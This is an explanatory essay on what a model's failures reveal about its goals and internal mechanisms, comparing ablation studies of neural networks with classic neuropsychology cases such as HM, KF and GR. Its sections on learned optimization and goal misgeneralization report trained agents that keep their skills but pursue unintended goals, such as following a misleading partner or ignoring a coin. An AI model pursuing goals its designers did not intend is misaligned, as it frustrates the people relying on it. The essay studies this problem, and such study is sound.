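# What a model's breakdowns can reveal about its goals and mechanisms

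## What counts as a breakdown, and what people infer from it

An AI model breaks down when it does a task well under ordinary conditions but does it badly, or does something else, when conditions change. Engineers study breakdowns to fix them. Researchers also study them because the way a model fails may indicate what it was computing, or what goals it was pursuing, while it still worked. Neurologists have reasoned this way about patients with brain injuries since the nineteenth century, and psychologists still disagree about how much such reasoning can establish.

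### What a trained network is

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between units. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The training objective is the quantity that these adjustments are meant to improve, such as the share of pictures labeled correctly or the reward an agent collects in a game.

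A network's designers specify how it learns, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After training, the network uses its weights to compute its output, and the training objective plays no further part. Nobody writes down the rules those weights implement, so a designer who wants to know them has to experiment.

### Three ways to make a model fail

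Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink is missing in a clinic that photographs the skin before any doctor has marked it.

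Ablation, or lesioning, means removing or overwriting part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. In language models the part is often an attention head, a component that carries information from some words in a text to the processing of others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two common methods, setting the head's output to zero and replacing it with its average over many inputs. Using the average makes it less likely that the rest of the network receives a value that never occurs in normal operation. An early study disabled the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little.

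An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs that closely resemble an original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. In a well-known case, small alterations led an image classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Distribution shift and adversarial inputs change only the network's inputs, whereas ablation changes the network itself, so an ablated model that fails is not quite the same system that worked before. People find adversarial inputs by searching, perhaps through thousands of candidates, and a failure that takes that much searching to find may be weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

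### Conclusions about mechanism and about goals

People draw two kinds of conclusion from a breakdown. The first is about mechanism, or which parts of the system do what. A full account of mechanism would describe the system's functional architecture, meaning its parts, what each does and how they are connected. For example, an experimenter might silence one attention head, see the score fall and conclude that the head performs some of the computation.

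*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines this inference and finds that it can go wrong even before anyone interprets the results. On a controlled copying task, one natural way of zeroing a head acted after the network had already mixed the outputs of all the heads. A corrected version acted before the mixing. The two versions' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

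The other kind of conclusion is about the goal, or what the behaviour is for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. In their example, a designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. A trained model's learned objective is what its behaviour is organised to bring about. It may differ from the training objective because training rewards good results regardless of the reason for them.

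Researchers disagree about what must be true of a model for it to have a learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues say a system optimises for something only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it. This is a claim about mechanism as well as goals, and behaviour alone cannot settle it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker definition, in which a goal is any task that the model's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not the network represents it. Under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour.

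### Two policies that training cannot tell apart

An invented example shows why normal performance isn't enough to identify a model's goal. A robot stands in a corridor with a bay at each end. One bay holds a parcel, and the robot earns a reward for reaching the parcel. A lamp is lit over one of the bays, and throughout training this happens to be the bay with the parcel. We can compare two policies for the robot, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every input.

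| Input | Policy "go to the parcel" | Policy "go to the lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: parcel left, lamp left | left | left |
| Training: parcel right, lamp right | right | right |
| New: parcel left, lamp right | left | right |

Both policies earn full reward in training, and no amount of further training on the same two inputs would separate them. The new input does, because if the robot goes right, it was not following the parcel policy.

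This doesn't show that the robot was following the lamp. There are four possible inputs, and training covers two of them. The robot could go left or right on each of the other two, so four policies fit the training record. Besides following the parcel or following the lamp, these are "go left if anything is on the left" and "go right if anything is on the right". A robot that goes right on the new input may be following the lamp or the last of these rules, and only a further test, with the parcel on the right and the lamp on the left, can distinguish them. With two actions and *n* untried inputs, 2<sup>*n*</sup> policies match the training record. For ten untried inputs that is 1,024, and each new test halves the number. Many of these policies are arbitrary lists that no training method is likely to produce, so an observer need not take them all equally seriously. But the reason to dismiss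 them comes from knowledge of how networks learn, not from the failure itself.

Real networks behave like this too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tried strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are wrongly nested. One group of networks accepted them, as a counting rule would, and another rejected them, as a nesting rule would.

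A small third group of networks judged strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have misjudged half of the invalid strings in training, so these networks cannot have been relying on it when they scored above 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but failed to do so on new ones. If they are right, an unfamiliar input can bring out a rule that had no detectable effect on normal performance, so a failure may not show what the model was doing all along.

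D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Even models that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like the starting weights, behaved differently on stress tests. One model's breakdown is therefore weak evidence about other models from the same procedure.

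### Competent failure and collapse

Some failures reveal much more about a model's goals than others. A model can fail competently, using its skills to reach the wrong result, or it can collapse and lose the skills themselves. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which moved through a simulated world full of obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It had learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the new partner, losing reward as it went.

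The first result suggests that the agent's skill depended on seeing the world the right way up, but it is compatible with almost any goal. The second is evidence that the agent had learned to follow its partner. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills under distribution shift but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal, using the example of a game-playing agent that ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

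Agents can behave consistently in unfamiliar surroundings, even when nothing in their training required it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 agents, each trained to reach either one object in a maze or two in sequence. They then put the agents in mazes containing two objects at once and, for each agent, gave every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

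Outside the laboratory, wrong goals and failures of capability are harder to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability, and an observer who sees only the bad outcome may be unable to tell which came first.

### Single and double dissociation

For conclusions about mechanism, the most influential pattern of failure comes from neuropsychology, the study of what brain injuries do to the mind. A dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Suppose an undamaged network scores 95 out of 100 on both arithmetic and spelling, and an experimenter ablates a different part in each of two copies. These scores are invented:

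| | Arithmetic | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 94 | 41 |
| Copy B | 38 | 93 |

Copy A alone shows a single dissociation. The missing part may have handled spelling, or spelling may just be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. Copy B rules out the second explanation, because a network in which spelling was merely more fragile would not lose arithmetic and keep spelling. Together the two rows form a double dissociation, which means that one case is impaired only on the first task and another only on the second. Separate parts for the two tasks would explain this, but other explanations remain possible. Some less clear-cut double dissociations are resource artefacts, which arise because two tasks respond differently to the loss of one shared resource.

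The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 and required the two patients to have injuries in different places. The philosopher Davies notes in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that later researchers dropped this condition because they wanted to learn about the components of the mind rather than their location in the brain. The classic pair of patients is HM and KF. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory of the time, that memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one, offered no good explanation for KF.

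### Three views of the evidence

Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) is the classic statement of the view that breakdowns expose what normal performance hides. His example is a bridge, which in ordinary use is just a level surface and reveals the properties of its materials only when overloaded. Gregory argues in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview, that breakdowns mislead. When a radio howls after losing a part, the remaining parts have become a different system, and the missing part was not a howl suppressor. Davies holds that a pattern of failure does not prove a theory by itself but can shift support between rival explanations.

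The three views part on these questions:

- Can one mechanism produce a double dissociation, and if so, which patterns still count in favour of two?
- Does a damaged network run the original computation with a piece missing, or a new computation?
- What has selective damage to language models shown about which parts do what?
- When a model acts skilfully in a new setting and reaches the wrong result, does its behaviour single out one goal among the several that fit?
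- Do adversarial and very unlikely inputs bring out what a model learned, or only what a determined search can find?
- When a language model misbehaves, is the cause an aim, a misunderstanding or noise?

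## The case that failures expose what normal performance hides

### Why a system that works well reveals little about itself

You can predict where the hands of a good clock will be at noon without knowing whether it runs on weights or a battery. Starting from cases like this, Simon treats every artefact and every evolved organism as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). When the two suit each other, an observer who knows the system's goal and surroundings can often predict its behaviour while knowing little about its interior. Someone who sees only Arctic snow can guess that many of the local animals are white. Normal behaviour is therefore poor evidence about mechanism, since many different interiors would have produced it.

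Simon's most detailed example is an electric motor that drives a planing machine. As the machine's bed slides back and forth, projections on the bed push a lever that reverses the motor. The timing of the reversals depends on the distance between the projections, so someone who records the motor's behaviour is mostly recording its task. If the task requires faster reversals than the motor can manage, the motor falls behind in a way that depends on its own electrical and mechanical properties, just as the way an overloaded bridge fails depends on the properties of the bridge.

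In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a later chapter of the same book, Simon extends the argument to people. An ant's path across a beach is complicated because the beach is complicated, and another small creature returning to the same place might take a similar path. He proposes that human thought, too, mostly reflects the problems people face, and that behaviour reveals only a few limiting properties of the inner system.

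Simon writes that under strain we learn about the aspects of a system's internal structure that most limited its performance. This claim is narrower than the bridge example may suggest. An engineer who examines a bridge that failed at a weak bolt learns about the bolt but little about the deck.

### Teuber's argument for a two-way pattern

Injuries can reveal more than a single overload can, because different injuries damage different parts, but it is hard to distinguish the loss of a part from a general weakening. Teuber took this problem from the psychologist Karl Lashley, whose work on rats Davies describes. Rats lost the ability to discriminate brightness only when Lashley damaged the visual cortex, but they lost a maze habit after equally large damage anywhere in the cortex. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed performance in a complex maze, while rats with as much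 as half the cortex damaged could still run a simple one. A rat with 30% damage would therefore fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simple one, and this could happen without a separate brain part for each.

Teuber's own example was injury to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which impairs people's ability to discriminate things by sight. If the same patients can still discriminate by touch, the reason may only be that sight is more vulnerable. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, injured somewhere else, with touch impaired and sight intact. Such a patient would show that sight is not simply more fragile than touch. Sight would also have survived the loss of some cortex, so it could not depend on the whole cortex, as the maze habit seemed to.

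Teuber called this pattern, a double dissociation, "what is needed for conclusive proof". Later proponents dropped the word "conclusive". The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the pattern is not logically sufficient for the inference, and in 1989 he wrote that "it is a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Resource artefacts, which the psychologist Tim Shallice analysed, are one reason for caution.

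### HM and the location of memory

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both of HM's temporal lobes, to a depth of about 8 cm, to try to reduce his epileptic seizures. The seizures became less incapacitating, but HM could no longer find his way to the bathroom or recognise the hospital staff. Scoville and Milner call this result "totally unexpected" in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). Half an hour after lunch, HM could not remember having eaten at all. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving.

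Tests found no deficit in his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but his score on a standard memory scale was 67. Patients with memory loss as severe as his could hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, but lost it as soon as their attention moved to something else.

*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* reports that for much of the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers thought memory was spread widely through the brain and that the amount of damage mattered more than its location. Scoville and Milner compared HM with nine other patients and found that memory suffered whenever surgeons had damaged the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides, and not otherwise. One woman had lost 9 cm of her right temporal lobe, including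 the hippocampus, and had no lasting memory impairment. The comparison did not fully separate location from amount, because two of the three patients with the most severe memory loss also had the largest removals on both sides.

HM's case fitted the theory that became dominant in the 1960s, in which memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one. Long-term memory would then need everything that short-term memory needs, plus something more, which HM had lost. The theory did not allow for the opposite pattern, in which a patient with a badly damaged short-term store still forms long-term memories.

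### KF and the change in theories of memory

KF showed the opposite pattern. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington suggested such a pattern to Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. They then tested KF, a man of 28 who had fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. In *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Warrington and Shallice (1969) report that when they read out digits at one per second, he correctly repeated all 20 single digits, 12 of 20 pairs and only 1 of 20 strings of four. He got worse with repeated attempts, and sometimes could not repeat even one digit.

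Warrington and Shallice tested whether poor hearing or poor speech explained this. They read KF long lists and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular number. He caught all 20 targets and made one false tap, so he could perceive each item at the speed used in the repetition test. They also let him answer by pointing to digits on a card instead of speaking, and he did no better.

His learning was close to normal. On a test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 for people in their twenties. He needed seven attempts to learn a list of ten spoken words, while healthy people needed nine on average. Two months later he could still recall seven of them.

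KF also failed less often when digits came more slowly. He repeated 8 of 30 pairs of digits when they came at two per second, 20 at one per second, and 29 at one every two seconds. Earlier experiments on healthy people had found that a slower pace helps recall from long-term memory but not from short-term memory. KF's improvement is therefore what we would expect if he was relying on his long-term store to make up for a damaged short-term one.

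Psychologists responded by adding a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken words. They also gave up the idea that this store does the general work of thinking. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called KF's case "the most devastating evidence" against that idea. Because patients like KF were rare, they had students repeat up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems, as Baddeley (2021) recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*. The students took about 50% longer, but their error rate stayed at about 5%, whereas reasoning should have collapsed as the digits filled the store if one store did both jobs. Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with three components: a system that controls attention and two temporary stores, one for verbal and one for visual material.

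A later patient helped Baddeley work out what the verbal store is for. PV, who had a deficit like KF's, learned pairs of familiar words at a normal rate. But when Baddeley's group tried to teach her eight Russian words, she had learned none by the time every healthy volunteer had learned them all. This suggested that the store helps people learn new words, a role that would be easy to miss in adults who already know their language. Baddeley and his colleagues then found that preventing healthy English speakers from rehearsing silently made it particularly hard to learn Finnish words.

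Critics argue that such patients are too few to support a general theory, and that they may have subtle language problems that the original tests missed. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) respond with nine patients like KF, the largest group so far. These patients correctly repeated an average of 24 out of 60 digit strings, compared with 55 for healthy people, yet did well at naming pictures and understanding words. A tenth patient, HS, named only half the pictures but repeated 39 digit strings. Bormann and colleagues overstate this double dissociation when they call it unequivocal, because HS's score of 39 was itself significantly below normal and two of the nine scored just below the normal range for naming. Still, a group of nine makes it hard to dismiss KF as an anomaly.

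Researchers still disagree about what these patients have lost. *The phonological store of working memory* argues that they perform much like healthy people prevented from rehearsing, so the evidence need not point to a damaged store. The objection to the old theory does not depend on the answer, because KF could learn far more than his immediate memory should have allowed under that theory, whether he had lost a store or the ability to rehearse.

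### GR and the route from print to meaning

The third classic case concerns reading. In 1944, GR, a 20-year-old soldier, fell from a lorry and his own gun shot him through the left side of the brain. For *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (1966), Marshall and Newcombe asked him to read about two thousand single words aloud. He read 45% of nouns correctly, 16% of adjectives and 6% of verbs. Of his errors on nouns, 69% were errors of meaning, such as reading "canary" as "parrot", "antique" as "vase" and "gnome" as "pixie".

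According to theories of reading at the time, people must convert print into sound before they can understand it. A healthy reader who sees "canary" and says "canary" fits this theory, but also fits a theory with a direct route from print to meaning. But Davies points out that when GR read "guilty" as "hangman", he did not produce a single correct speech sound, though his answer was plainly related to the word's meaning. He had got from print to some of the meaning without the sound. When Freda Newcombe told John Marshall about these errors, he too said that they were impossible and that she must be mistaken. Later theories of reading included both routes.

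Marshall and Newcombe considered whether GR was just saying whatever the words brought to mind. People who do that often produce opposites, but GR never did. He also seemed to know when he was wrong, and would say "Not quite right". He could repeat spoken words without error, so he had not lost the ability to pronounce them. But his errors varied. He was retested on 100 of the words he had misread as words with related meanings. A week after the first test, he made the same error on 37%, made a different error of meaning on 27% and read 18% correctly. His route to meaning apparently still worked, but imprecisely.

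### Why these cases were persuasive

The abilities that KF and GR kept refuted the old theories. An injury can ruin a skill for many reasons, so an impairment alone is weak evidence about how the skill works. A skill that survives the loss of something it supposedly requires is much harder to explain. Under those theories, KF should not have been able to learn word lists, and GR should not have come close to the meaning of "guilty". This reasoning assumes that the injured brain had not developed a new way of doing the task.

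It also mattered that the theories were definite enough to be wrong. Shallice and Marshall each called the pattern impossible before examining the patient, so nobody could say afterwards that the old theory had allowed for it. The impairments were selective, too, in the ways that mattered to the argument. KF spelled at the level of a six-year-old and GR could hold only three items in short-term memory, but these other problems made little difference because they could not explain why the disputed abilities had survived.

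### Inputs that separate a model's possible goals

When two goals call for the same action on every training input, as with the robot in the corridor, only an input on which they call for different actions can show which goal the model learned. Similarly, psychologists could not distinguish the rival theories of memory by studying only healthy people, but the theories made different predictions about KF.

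An input can separate two goals without being difficult, which is where the argument about goals departs from Simon's. If the lamp is lit at the end away from the parcel, the two policies send the robot to different bays, though the walk is no harder than before. A parcel too heavy to lift would tax the robot in Simon's sense, and an observer might learn how strong its motors are, but both policies would still send it to the same bay. Researchers who want to know about a model's goals therefore look for situations in which the model can still act skilfully but the candidate goals would lead to different actions, as when experimenters moved the coin that a game-playing agent seemed to be seeking.

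A competent failure in such a situation is evidence that the model was not pursuing the intended goal, much as KF's learning was evidence against the old theory of memory. If the model had been pursuing that goal and still had the skills to achieve it, it should have succeeded. It remains unclear which goal it was pursuing instead, just as psychologists still disagree about what KF had lost.

Generalising from one network is harder than generalising from one patient. Davies notes that neuropsychologists assume all uninjured people share the same mental architecture, which lets them draw conclusions about everyone from a single patient. Researchers cannot assume this of networks produced by an underspecified training procedure. However, an experimenter can keep an intact copy of a network and run it and the damaged version on the same inputs, while neuropsychologists rarely have detailed test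 results from before an injury.

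## The case that failures mislead about normal function

### Gregory's radio

An experimenter who compares an intact system with a damaged copy can measure exactly what the damage changed and still not know what the missing part was for. The vision psychologist Richard Gregory made this point in his 1961 essay *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*, using the example of a radio that howls after losing a part. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he complained that many neurologists reason as if the missing part were a howl suppressor. When a patient develops a new symptom after losing brain tissue, they conclude that the tissue had been preventing it.

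Radios often howl because of feedback. A radio amplifies a weak signal, and if some of the output leaks back to the input, the radio amplifies it again. If the amplifier multiplies signals by 50 and a thousandth of the output leaks back, each trip round the loop multiplies the leaked signal by 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so it dies away. If removing a component that steadies the power supply then increases the leak to three hundredths, each trip multiplies the signal by 1.5, and it grows until the loudspeaker howls. The howl depends on the amplifier as much as on the leak, so removing the amplifier would stop it, but producing a howl is not the amplifier's function.

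Gregory accepted that different regions of the brain do different things, at least very broadly, but he doubted anyone could work out what each region does by removing it, since the remaining regions would then behave differently. He thought brain scans had the same problem, because a region that becomes more active during a task is still interacting with all the others.

His example casts doubt on explanations of lost abilities, like those of HM and KF, as well as explanations of new symptoms. A howling radio has lost an ability too, because nobody can hear the music. A tester who recorded only whether the set played music would conclude that the missing component was part of the machinery for music, and would not learn that the set had become unstable.

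### Chater's three examples

Teuber's double dissociation rules out some mistakes that observers can make when they study a single damaged system, such as concluding that a task has its own machinery when it is only more fragile. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), the psychologist Nick Chater gives three examples in which a double dissociation would still lead an observer to the wrong conclusion.

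Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, apart perhaps from some subtle chemistry late in the process, but someone who knew no anatomy might infer from these two cases that the systems are separate. The example is stronger than Chater makes it, because an allergy is an immune reaction and the patient's digestion may be healthy. Two tasks can share nearly all their machinery, and if each also needs one tiny component of its own, losing that component can produce an arbitrarily large dissociation. The size of a dissociation therefore doesn't indicate how much two tasks share.

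Chater's second example counts against even the weaker claim that each task must have at least some component of its own. One athlete has blisters from too much javelin practice but can still put the shot, while another has blisters from the shot but can still throw the javelin. Both events use essentially the whole body, including the same hand, but they press on different parts of that hand.

Suppose the javelin presses on the fingers with a force of 8 and on the palm with a force of 3, while the shot presses on the fingers with 3 and on the palm with 8. Healthy skin tolerates 10 and blistered skin tolerates 5. An athlete with blistered fingers can then put the shot but not throw the javelin, and one with a blistered palm can throw the javelin but not put the shot, even though each event uses both patches of skin.

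The two events at least rely on each patch to different degrees. Chater's third example lacks even this difference. Most people stand up to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, and a right-handed person does both with the right hand. If that hand is injured, the person can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left hand. If the legs are injured, the person can write from a chair but can no longer pick fruit. This double dissociation comes entirely from the back-up strategies available for each task, and it would appear even if healthy people used every part equally in both.

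The third example poses the most serious problem for the argument from the classic patients, which relied on abilities that had survived. An ability can survive because the person now exercises it in another way. KF, for example, may have been using his long-term store to repeat digits. Artificial networks can have back-ups too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model causes another layer to increase its effect.

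Chater asks the reader to imagine that the bodies are invisible, so the observer sees only writing appear and fruit disappear. A psychologist with only test scores is in much the same position. Anyone who could see the fruit picker would notice the change of hands at once, and researchers can similarly record what happens inside an artificial network before and after damaging it.

### Blind spots and circuits

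Shallice, who tested KF, also gave an example of a double dissociation without separate modules (components that each do a distinct job). Part of the visual cortex contains a map of what a person sees, so damage to one patch of it leaves a blind spot in the corresponding place. Suppose one patient can see a flash of light at the lower right but not at the upper left, and a second patient has the opposite problem. Detecting flashes in the two places is then doubly dissociated, even though the cortex does the same kind of work for both places and the map has no boundary between them.

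If a tester divides the visual field into 100 squares, there are 4,950 pairs of squares, and suitable injuries could produce a double dissociation for any of them. A finer grid would give more pairs, so the number of supposed modules would depend on the grid. The tester would be right to conclude that different patches of cortex serve different places, but wrong to treat a difference of location as a difference of function. The psychologist David Plaut obtained a double dissociation from an artificial network that had no separate module for either task.

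Damage can also fail to reveal modules that a system does have. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes an experiment in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose design they knew. It concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal the modules.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a much larger system with a known design, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to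 run the original games. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says the chip was attractive because, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

The two researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of one animal. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

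No transistor on the chip is specific to any game. Each game is a list of instructions in memory, which the chip fetches one after another and carries out with general-purpose circuits, such as one that adds two numbers. If the loss of one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and the loss of another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two lesions form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from such results that each transistor is specific to the game it stops.

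A general-purpose part can seem to serve a single program. Suppose three programs calculate 3 + 4, 5 + 2 and 7 + 1. Computers add in binary, column by column, and carry a 1 whenever a column adds up to more than 1. The first two sums, 011 + 100 and 101 + 010, need no carrying because neither has two 1s in the same column. The third, 111 + 001, needs a carry from every column. If a fault stops the adder from carrying, the first two programs still give 7, but the third gives 6 instead of 8. An experimenter who tested only these programs might call the broken part the "7 + 1 circuit", though the same fault would ruin 6 + 3 and many other sums. Jonas and Kording likewise thought that their findings about particular transistors were unlikely to generalise to other games.

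The two larger groups of transistors are hardly more informative. Those whose removal made no difference may do work that none of the three games needs in order to start, and those whose removal stopped every game could be doing almost anything the chip needs to run. In a preprint a year earlier, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude the single-game transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published paper they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can establish.

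This should have been an easy case. The chip has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could disable any transistor cleanly. Brains are much messier, and healthy regions may take over the work of damaged ones.

Part of the problem was the choice of tasks, since starting a video game uses many circuits at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Neuropsychologists try to narrow their tasks in this way, as Warrington and Shallice did when they tested KF. But Jonas and Kording think it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find behaviour that requires the brain to do only one thing. They add that removing larger pieces, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might reveal roughly which part does what, but they do not think that locating a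 function amounts to understanding it.

The comparison with brains and neural networks has limits, however. The games are in memory and the chip's circuits are general-purpose, so an engineer knows in advance that no transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. A trained network's skills, by contrast, depend on its weights, and training could in principle produce a part that serves only spelling. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of parts like the chip's would describe it at all. The experiment proves that damage can have selective effects where no part is specialised for the task, but it doesn't show how often this happens in brains and neural networks.

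### The search for pure cases

In 2001, Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone made the broader objection that researchers who look for dissociations between modules already assume that the mind has modules. They argued that this assumption then determines which patients count as evidence. Their main example was reading research, in which psychologists had used a well-known double dissociation to argue for separate reading modules.

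The argument for modules relies on pure cases, patients who have lost one module and nothing else. Most brain injuries do several kinds of harm, so researchers have to exclude impure cases, and their theory determines which cases count as impure. For example, a patient might have trouble both reading unfamiliar words and repeating them. A psychologist who believes in a module for reading unfamiliar words could exclude the patient for having a second, unrelated speech problem, while a rival who thinks reading and repetition share a component could treat the patient as a pure case of damage to that component.

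Van Orden and his colleagues concluded that such disputes have no natural end. Each side looks for purer cases, and the list of reasons to exclude patients keeps growing. A stricter researcher than Bormann and colleagues, for example, could have excluded their patient HS for the below-normal digit score. Because researchers never agree on a fixed set of pure cases, they also keep dividing the mind into more modules.

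*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticises the same practice on statistical grounds. Strong dissociations are rare and may be flukes, while the far more common weak ones suggest that functions blend gradually into one another across the cortex. Suppose one patient in a thousand does much worse on task A than on task B purely by chance, and another in a thousand does the reverse. Among 5,000 patients we would expect about five of each, and a researcher who published only those ten cases would seem to have found a strong double dissociation.

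Chance is a poor explanation of the classic cases, because a fluke should disappear when the patient is tested again, and KF's deficit did not. But even with retesting, a theory that ignores the much larger number of patients with weak dissociations will tend to make the mind look more sharply divided than it is.

### What a single dissociation can rule out

Chater grants that brain injuries can still be useful evidence about the mind, because even one dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. His example is phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read most familiar words but have trouble with invented ones such as "blint". This is a challenge for some simulated networks that model reading. If a network uses the same connections to pronounce both kinds of word, damage that ruins its pronunciation of one kind should also harm the other.

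Using a dissociation to refute a theory differs logically from using one to argue for modules. The argument for modules is that separate modules would make a double dissociation possible, and one has been observed, so there must be separate modules. This inference is invalid because blisters and blind spots also make the pattern possible. The argument against a theory starts from the premise that the theory makes a pattern impossible. If that premise is true and the pattern occurs, the theory is wrong, whatever the correct explanation is. Shallice in effect supplied that premise when he called KF's pattern impossible.

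Back-ups complicate even this argument. If a right-handed person injures that hand and picks fruit with the other, this shows that people don't need their right hand to pick fruit, but it is no evidence against the claim that right-handed people normally use it. The old theory of memory was a claim about what is needed, so KF counts against it even if he was using a back-up, provided that he had the back-up before his accident. His case is weaker evidence about which route healthy people normally use.

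## The case that failures only shift support between rival explanations

KF's learning could refute the old theory of memory because that theory made such learning impossible. Most theories only make a failure more or less probable, so the failure neither proves nor refutes them. Davies thinks this is normal in science, and that a double dissociation can only shift support from one theory towards another.

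### No special rule for dissociations

Critics of neuropsychology often attack the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules, and Chater's example of blistered athletes shows that this inference is invalid. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never relied on it as a rule of logic. No evidence in any science logically entails the theory that explains it, because an explanation must go beyond the evidence. He notes that psychologists accept this about reaction times without dismissing them as evidence, yet a well-known paper is called "Why double dissociations don't mean much".

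Davies may be a little generous to his colleagues. Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", and in 1988 Shallice complained that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". But the evidence can still be useful even if some people have overstated it.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies says neuropsychologists use inference to the best explanation, which means favouring the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. A doctor reasons this way when choosing the diagnosis that best accounts for a set of symptoms. Davies follows the account of the philosopher Peter Lipton, who divides the process into shortlisting plausible candidates and choosing among them. Lipton also distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one most probable given the evidence, from the loveliest,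 the one that would provide the most understanding if correct. He argues that loveliness can be a guide to likeliness.

If the list of candidate explanations is poor, the inference can go wrong before anyone compares them. Early theories in neuropsychology were diagrams of boxes and arrows. A diagram with a separate box for each task could explain a double dissociation, at least in outline, but a diagram in which the tasks shared every box could not. The explanation with separate boxes was therefore accepted because it had no serious rival. Davies thinks simulated neural networks contributed mainly by making other explanations detailed enough to be serious rivals.

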